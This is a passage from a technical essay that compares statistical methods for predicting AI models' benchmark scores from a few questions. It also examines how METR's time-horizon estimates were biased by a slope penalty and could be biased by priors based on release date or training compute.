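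According to Zhang and colleagues, P-IRT extends the anchor-point predictor by replacing its linear regression with an IRT model, and the error for stronger models drops from 13.4 to 5.1 points. A logistic curve fitted to the known models also gives predictions for higher abilities, and these can approach 100%. The comparison does not separate this advantage from that of having no prior, since the linear regression differs from P-IRT in both respects. Running P-IRT on the same answers with and without a normal prior would separate them.

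P-IRT still depends on the known models through its item parameters. As in the adaptive tests, these parameters can be wrong at high abilities, especially for questions that no known model solved. Such errors can raise or lower a predicted score, depending on which questions the new model has answered. With 200 questions, P-IRT's error was 1.3 points in the same pool but 3.0 for stronger models, compared with 2.0 for plain sampling.

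GP-IRT tries to limit the damage by mixing the P-IRT prediction with a weighted share of right answers. The share of right answers receives the weight

b² / (b² + v)

where b estimates the systematic error of the IRT predictions and v the variance of the share right. To estimate b, Maia Polo and colleagues split the known models in two, fit the IRT model on one half and check its predictions on the other. A check among known models will usually miss errors that appear only at higher abilities. GP-IRT will then rely too heavily on the IRT predictions for a stronger model. It did slightly better than P-IRT in the stronger-model condition, with an error of 4.7 points, but not better than plain sampling.

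Estimating several abilities without a prior could also make scores unstable. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) followed models through pretraining and found that tinyBenchmarks estimates produced visibly noisier curves than full benchmark scores. The extra noise also appeared in a version that only took a weighted average of the 100 selected answers, so the missing prior cannot be the only cause.

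### How AIPW corrects a prediction

Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) comes from the statistics of missing data. Here the missing data are the new model's answers to the questions it did not take. The method has four steps:

1. The new model answers n questions drawn at random from the N in the benchmark.
2. A ridge regression learns to predict those answers, using the known models' results on the same questions.
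3. The regression predicts the new model's result on every question, answered or not.
4. The average predictions for the two sets of questions show whether the sample was unusually easy or hard, and the method adjusts the observed share right accordingly.

The regression in step 2 works across questions, with the new model's own answers as its target. The ridge regression in the previous comparison works across known models and never uses a new model's answers to set its weights. In simplified form, the AIPW estimate is

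share right on the sample + (1 − n/N) × (average prediction for unanswered questions − average prediction for answered questions)

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and the new model gets 40 of its 50 right, or 80%. The predictions average 78% on those 50 questions and 74% on the other 950. The sample therefore seems 4 points too easy, and the estimate is

80 + 0.95 × (74 − 78) = 76.2%

If the regression underestimated this model by 20 points on every question, the two averages would be 58% and 54%, but their difference would still be −4 points and the estimate would still be 76.2%. A constant bias toward weaker models' scores therefore cancels out, whereas a method that reported the predictions directly would keep all of it.

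Uneven errors do not cancel exactly in a single sample. But because the method draws the questions at random, such errors are about as likely to raise the estimate as to lower it, and their effect fades as the sample grows. AIPW is therefore a consistent estimator even when the regression is poor, like plain sampling. Its advantage over plain sampling is lower variance. The share of the variance that it can remove is at most

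ρ² / (1 + n/N)

where ρ is the correlation between the predicted and actual results across questions. If the regression predicts nothing useful, ρ is zero and AIPW does no better than plain sampling.

With 50 questions, AIPW reduced the error of plain sampling by an average of 30.4% for models from the same pool but only 12.6% for stronger models. If n/N is negligible, these reductions correspond to correlations of roughly 0.7 and 0.5. The drop makes sense because the regression uses only the known models' results on each question. It therefore predicts the same result for any two questions that every known model failed, even if the new model can solve only one of them. The stronger the new model is, the larger the share of its failures that fall on such questions.

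Zhang and colleagues measured similarity by how often two models succeed or fail on the same questions, beyond the agreement expected from their accuracies alone. AIPW and almost every other method except plain sampling tended to have larger errors for new models that were less similar to the known ones. On ImageNet, AIPW with 50 questions had a smaller average error than plain sampling with 100, after adjusting for each model's accuracy. Plain sampling with 100 questions was better for the least similar models.

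AIPW still beat plain sampling on 18 of the 19 benchmarks in the stronger-model condition, but the gain is modest, and asking more questions is a simple alternative. For stronger models, plain sampling with 100 questions had an error of 3.1 points, compared with 4.0 for AIPW with 50. In the same-pool condition, ridge regression with 50 questions had an average error of 2.9 points, compared with 3.3 for plain sampling with 100. These averages do not support Zhang and colleagues' claim that plain sampling with twice the data beats every other method even in the same pool.

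### A replication with selected questions

Bowyer and colleagues repeated the stronger-model test on seven benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They used results that Zhang and colleagues had already processed, so the replication checks the methods on overlapping data rather than on new models. Each run had 30 known models, and each new model answered 10% of the questions. The known models came from the weakest 50% in one version and the weakest 70% in another, and the new models were always the strongest 30%.

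Bowyer and colleagues' main method selects questions that each help predict the full score but overlap little with one another. It then applies kernel ridge regression, which also uses combinations of two answers. The next table gives average absolute errors in percentage points. Its last two columns show the share of pairs of new models that each method puts in the wrong order, converted from the study's rank correlations.

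| Method | Error, same pool | Error, weakest 70% known | Error, weakest 50% known | Wrong order, same pool | Wrong order, weakest 50% known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge, selected questions | 1.5 | 7.6 | 10.5 | 8% | 24% |
| Ridge, selected questions | 1.8 | 8.1 | 11.3 | 9% | 30% |
| GP-IRT | 1.9 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 10% | 13% |
| Plain sampling | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 12% | 12% |
| AIPW | 2.4 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 12% | 12% |

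As in the original study, the ranking of the methods reversed for stronger models. AIPW had the smallest error, though its confidence interval overlapped with that of plain sampling. Regression failed even when the known models came from the weakest 70%, which leaves no gap between the known and new models, so these predictions can fail even when a new model is not far above the pool.

The wrong orderings show that regression is only partly like a prior on ability. On a fixed test of a single ability, a normal prior preserves the order of examinees. Regression, however, gives each question its own weight, learned from weak models, and those weights can be wrong for telling strong models apart. A strong model can then rank below a weaker one because the questions it solved have little weight.

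Bowyer and colleagues also held out whole families of models, such as all the Qwen or all the Llama models, without requiring the held-out models to be stronger. On the six benchmarks in this test, the error of kernel ridge regression stayed at 1.5 points, and GP-IRT's error rose only from 1.8 to 2.1. Since predicting scores for an unfamiliar family added little error, the large errors in the other test probably result from the difference in strength.

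### Newer models and unseen tasks

This distinction matters for the test of newer models in tinyBenchmarks. Maia Polo and colleagues treated the newest quarter of 395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard as new. With 100 questions per benchmark, their best methods had an average error of about 2 points, and they concluded that the approach remains practical for newer, more capable models. But the new models in their test on MMLU, a broad benchmark of academic questions, all came out between 30 December and 18 January, and many were probably no stronger than the best of the older ones. The test of ATLAS on later models has the same problem. Zhang and colleagues sorted models by score rather than date, so their test is a better guide to what happens when capabilities jump.

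Maia Polo and colleagues warn that a rapid increase in capabilities could cause extrapolation errors. Like Hofmann and colleagues, they recommend regular updates with results from newer models, but they would update the selected questions as well as the item parameters. An update helps only after some of the stronger models have been run on the full benchmark, so it can't improve the predicted score of the first model at a new level.

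*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) uses "extrapolation" in a different sense, to mean predicting a new model's results on tasks it has not attempted. The study covers 163 tasks and 65 models, split at random into 55 for calibration and 10 for testing. After only 16 questions, it predicted accuracy on 112 unseen tasks with an average error below 7 points. This is good evidence that a few questions can predict performance across many tasks, but it provides no direct evidence about models stronger than the calibration pool. The main analysis also leaves out reasoning models, which work through problems at length before they answer.

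Unlike P-IRT, the method of Krumdick and colleagues puts a prior on the new model's abilities. To get stable estimates from very few answers, they use MAP estimation with a normal prior whose mean and covariance come from the calibration models. If the test measured a single ability, 16 items with discrimination 1, perfectly matched to the model's ability, would give a test information of 4. The prior would then lower the ability estimate of a model 4 standard deviations above the calibration average by about 0.8 standard deviations.

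## METR's time horizons: a penalty that raised the strongest models' scores

Although a prior on ability pulls a strong examinee's score down towards the calibration population, a prior on the steepness of the curve that relates success to difficulty can push the same score up. A prior of this second kind raised the time horizons estimated for the strongest models by METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems.

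### A score in human working time

A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, using 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning. For most tasks, they timed professionals and used the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3 (2025) had one of 110 minutes. The later version of the task suite has 228 tasks, none longer than 30 hours.

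The chance of success follows a logistic curve:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This resembles the 2PL, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. But the difficulties come from how long humans take, so calibrating them doesn't require a pool of earlier models. The slope β also varies by examinee, whereas the 2PL's discrimination varies by item.

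METR chooses h and β for each model to maximise a weighted log-likelihood:

sum over tasks of w × [S × log P + (1 − S) × log(1 − P)]

S is the share of the model's attempts at a task that succeed. The weight w is one over the square root of the number of tasks in the same family, which keeps large groups of similar tasks from dominating the result. The method uses no calibration population and no prior on ability. It fits each model separately, so removing all the other models from the data would not change a model's horizon.

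### What the penalty did

In a research note of March 2026, METR described a mistake in this procedure. Until 3 March, its software had maximised

C × (weighted log-likelihood) − β²

with C set to 10. Subtracting β² has the same effect as a normal prior on the slope, centred on zero. METR has since raised C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

The penalty flattened every curve. It didn't act on h directly, but h moved because the fitted curve still had to match the model's overall success. Setting the derivative with respect to h to zero gives

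sum of w × P = sum of w × S

with or without the penalty. If a flatter curve predicts fewer successes on short tasks, it has to predict more on long ones. When most of the tasks are easy for the model, the curve then reaches 50% further out. A completely flat curve at 80% would never reach it.

Suppose a suite has equal numbers of tasks at 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 minutes. A strong model has a true horizon of 256 minutes, and its log-odds of success, log(P/(1 − P)), fall by 0.5 each time the length doubles. Its success rates are 98%, 95%, 88%, 73% and 50%, which average 81%. With a flatter slope of 0.4 and the same horizon, the predicted average would be only 78%. Matching the 81% average at that slope requires a horizon of 370 minutes, which gives predicted rates of 97%, 93%, 86%, 73% and 55%. These predictions are slightly too low at the three shortest lengths, which offsets the one that is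 too high at the longest.

The next table repeats the calculation for a weak model and a middling one. It also gives the 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds four times in five. The bottom row is for a test with 10 tasks at each length, and it uses a normal prior on ability instead of penalizing the slope. The prior is centred on 16 minutes, with a standard deviation of two doublings.

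| | Weak model | Middling model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| True 50% horizon | 1 min | 16 min | 4 h 16 min |
| 50% horizon with the flatter slope | 41 s | 16 min | 6 h 10 min |
| True 80% horizon | 9 s | 2 min 20 s | 37 min |
| 80% horizon with the flatter slope | 4 s | 1 min 27 s | 34 min |
| 50% horizon with a prior on ability | 1 min 27 s | 16 min | 2 h 56 min |

The prior on ability pulls the weak and strong models' estimated 50% horizons together, while the penalty on the slope, which is also a kind of prior, pushes them apart. The true horizons are 8 doublings apart, but the flatter curves put them 9.1 doublings apart.

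METR's results follow the same pattern. The penalty tended to raise 50% horizons for strong models and lower them for weak ones, with less effect on those in between. It generally lowered 80% horizons for all models. Removing the penalty reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. For earlier models, the 80% horizons changed more than the 50% horizons, as in the table.

Kwa and colleagues estimated that horizons had doubled every 207 days since 2019. At that rate, the largest correction, a 20% cut, equals about a third of a doubling, or a little over two months of progress. They also reported in 2025 that the trend was not sensitive to regularization, the general name for penalties of this kind. That is plausible for the models of the time, whose horizons were far shorter than the longest tasks in the suite, and the penalty began to matter as models' horizons approached the length of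 those tasks.

### How better results can lower a horizon

A curve can be too flat even without a penalty. The logistic formula predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but models sometimes fail them. One failure lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9 if the curve gives the task a 99.9% chance of success, but by only 3.0 if it gives 95%. The fitted curve is therefore flatter than a fit to the longer tasks alone would be, which raises the 50% horizon of a strong model.

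METR checked this with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model whose 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes was the longest at the time. When METR changed the data so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell to about 9 hours and its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

So the model could have had a longer 50% horizon by doing worse on easy tasks. In a 2PL with fixed item parameters, an extra right answer can never lower the MLE. In METR's estimate it can, because the same answers determine both the horizon and the slope. An earlier METR note described a related effect, in which doing better on very long tasks can lower the 80% horizon.

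### One slope for every model

METR saw little reason to pull slopes towards zero but thought it more sensible to pull them towards their average, since each model's own slope is a noisy estimate. To test this, METR left out one model's attempts at one family of tasks, fitted the curve to the rest and predicted the missing results, then repeated this for every model and family. The predictions kept improving as the pull got stronger. An infinitely strong pull gives all models the same slope, and this version did best of all the methods METR compared, on both squared error and log-likelihood.

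Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, confirmed the finding with METR's data on 26 models. They divided the task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. The common slope predicted more accurately than separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures. Shrinking the slopes together works as intended here because they do seem to be similar. Using a common slope also removes most of the oddity with easy tasks. When the slope is held fixed, a model's horizon depends only on its weighted total of successes, as ability does in the Rasch model, so one more success can only raise it.

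For Opus 4.6, METR's figures imply that the common slope lowers the 50% horizon from 12 hours to about 8 hours 20 minutes and raises the 80% horizon from about 70 minutes to 96 minutes. The curves with and without the common slope cross at tasks of about three and a half hours, where both predict a success rate of about 68%. They differ mainly in how fast predicted success falls for longer tasks, of which the suite has few.

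Errors in the task lengths account for part of the gap. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts take between a third and three times the task's true length. When nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, a researcher estimates its length, and these estimates are even noisier. The longest recorded lengths are therefore more likely to be too long than too short, which is the same regression to the mean that motivates Kelley's formula. METR added further noise to the lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to lengths without noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes with its own slope and 7 hours 51 minutes with the common one. The agreement is encouraging, but the adjustment is very uncertain, and METR could not rule out a true reduction of anywhere from zero to 60% for frontier models.

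In METR's own refits, reasonable alternative curves lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. An account published by MindStudio, a software vendor, contradicts this, saying that the penalty had lowered the 50% horizon and that a common slope would raise the published figures by about 35%.

All of these changes are small compared with the uncertainty from which tasks happen to be in the suite. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. The problem has persisted, and METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes capabilities relevant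 to AI R&D as getting harder to measure.

### Letting the release date into the score

METR doesn't use the trend across models to estimate any individual model's time horizon, even though its test provides little information about the strongest models. It first estimates each model's horizon from that model's results, then fits a line through the logarithms of the horizons by release date. Nguyen and Fithian stress that the statistical model that produces the horizons doesn't use release dates, so the exponential growth in the plot is an empirical finding.

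A joint Bayesian model does both steps at once:

ability = trend at the release date + the model's own deviation

This is a latent regression with release date as the background variable, so each model's prior is centred on the trend at its release date. The prior's standard deviation, σ, is the typical size of the deviations from that trend.

The approach has the advantages of carrying the uncertainty about each ability through to the trend and giving less weight to models that the test measured poorly. Epoch AI, a research group, has also moved to a Bayesian model for its Capabilities Index, which uses IRT to combine many benchmarks into one scale. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) credits the change with better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

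But the data do not determine the shape of the trend. In a Bayesian refit of METR's data up to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a straight line, a quadratic, a power curve and a curve that levels off all fitted about equally well but gave very different forecasts. The prior for a model released after the data end is centred on one of these forecasts.

Opus 4.6 shows how much this could matter. Its 95% interval spans 3.6 doublings, which corresponds to a standard error of about 0.93 doublings if the errors are roughly normal on that scale. Suppose models typically fall within half a doubling of the trend, so σ is 0.5. The weight on the answers is then

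0.5² / (0.5² + 0.93²) = 0.22

and the trend gets the other 78%.

According to Cotra, the previous leader, Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours and came out two and a half months earlier. Going from 5 hours to 12 is a gain of 1.26 doublings. At one doubling every 207 days, the trend predicts only 0.37. If Opus 4.5 was exactly on the trend, the joint model would report a gain of

0.22 × 1.26 + 0.78 × 0.37 = 0.57 doublings

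and a horizon of 7.4 hours for Opus 4.6. Kwa and colleagues also found a faster doubling time of 143 days among models from 2024. With that trend, the same answers give 8.1 hours.

These figures somewhat exaggerate the pull, because all models take the same tasks. Their errors are therefore correlated, and the test measures the difference between two models a little better than it measures either one. Still, the date-based prior would remove more than half of the apparent jump in this example. That would be an improvement if the jump was mostly noise, and Cotra does not take the 12 hours literally. But if the jump was real, the prior would hide most of it, and a real jump is what a forecaster most wants to know about.

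A date-based prior can also raise a new model's score if the model has improved less than the trend predicts. The next table is for the successor to a model with a 12-hour horizon, assuming the trend predicts one doubling between the two releases.

| Successor's horizon from the answers alone | Reported, with a weight of 0.22 on the answers | Reported, with a weight of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 21 hours | 13 hours |
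| 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| 48 hours | 28 hours | 45 hours |

On the poorly measured test, a successor that had not improved would be credited with more than three quarters of a doubling, and one that had improved by two doublings would appear only slightly above the trend. Plotted against release date, such scores would lie closer to the trend line than the true abilities do, and a reader could easily mistake the smoothness for independent evidence of steady progress.

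An evaluator can avoid this by publishing the estimate from the answers alone next to the joint one. To find out whether progress has sped up or stalled, the evaluator should allow for a change in the trend within the joint model and estimate it from the answers of several new AI models together. With only one new AI model, the evaluator can't distinguish a change in the trend from an unusually good or bad release.

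### Ability and computing power

Date is only a stand-in for whatever makes newer models better. One of the causes is the amount of computation used in training, which researchers count in FLOP, or arithmetic operations. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, link it to ability with

θ ≈ a × log(FLOP) + b

The study used 6,612 checkpoints of language models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 25 data mixtures. It aimed to predict, from the smaller models, which mixtures would produce the best models with 1 billion parameters. Truong and colleagues calibrated the questions on the models from five randomly chosen mixtures. They then estimated the abilities of the remaining models from 50 questions per benchmark, and fitted a separate line for each mixture.

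Truong and colleagues estimate the abilities first and then fit the line, as METR does with its trend, so the line is not a prior and the amount of computation does not influence a model's measured ability. The method ranked the mixtures as well as or better than conventional scaling laws on seven of the ten benchmarks. It found no useful trend on the other three, which Truong and colleagues attribute to questions that are too similar in difficulty and discrimination.

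These results provide little evidence about models above the calibration population, because the five calibration mixtures covered the same range of model sizes as the rest. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that their method is limited to established benchmarks because it needs question difficulties estimated from earlier models' answers. They note that ordinary scaling laws can be extended to amounts of computation that nobody has tried.

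The study's preferred version could help with stronger models, though, because it uses the probability that a model gives to the correct choice instead of marking answers right or wrong. Even a question that every calibration model gets wrong can then have a finite difficulty estimate without a prior, if the models' probabilities for the correct choice differ. Evaluators can use this method only if they have access to the probabilities, or can run a model many times on each question and use its success rate.

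An evaluator could use the line as a prior by centring a new model's ability on a × log(FLOP) + b. Like the date-based prior, this would reduce the number of questions needed if the model followed the line. But it would also pull the ability estimate toward the line when the model departed from it, including when ability improved suddenly at the largest size.

The risk is greater across developers, because computation is only one source of progress. Two models trained with the same number of operations would start from the same prior, even if one had much better data or training methods, and this would understate the better model's lead. The prior would also somewhat raise the score of a model whose large training run had failed to make it stronger. It would be safer to use the predicted ability to choose the first questions, as van der Linden and Pashley suggested for human examinees, and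 to leave it out of the final score.
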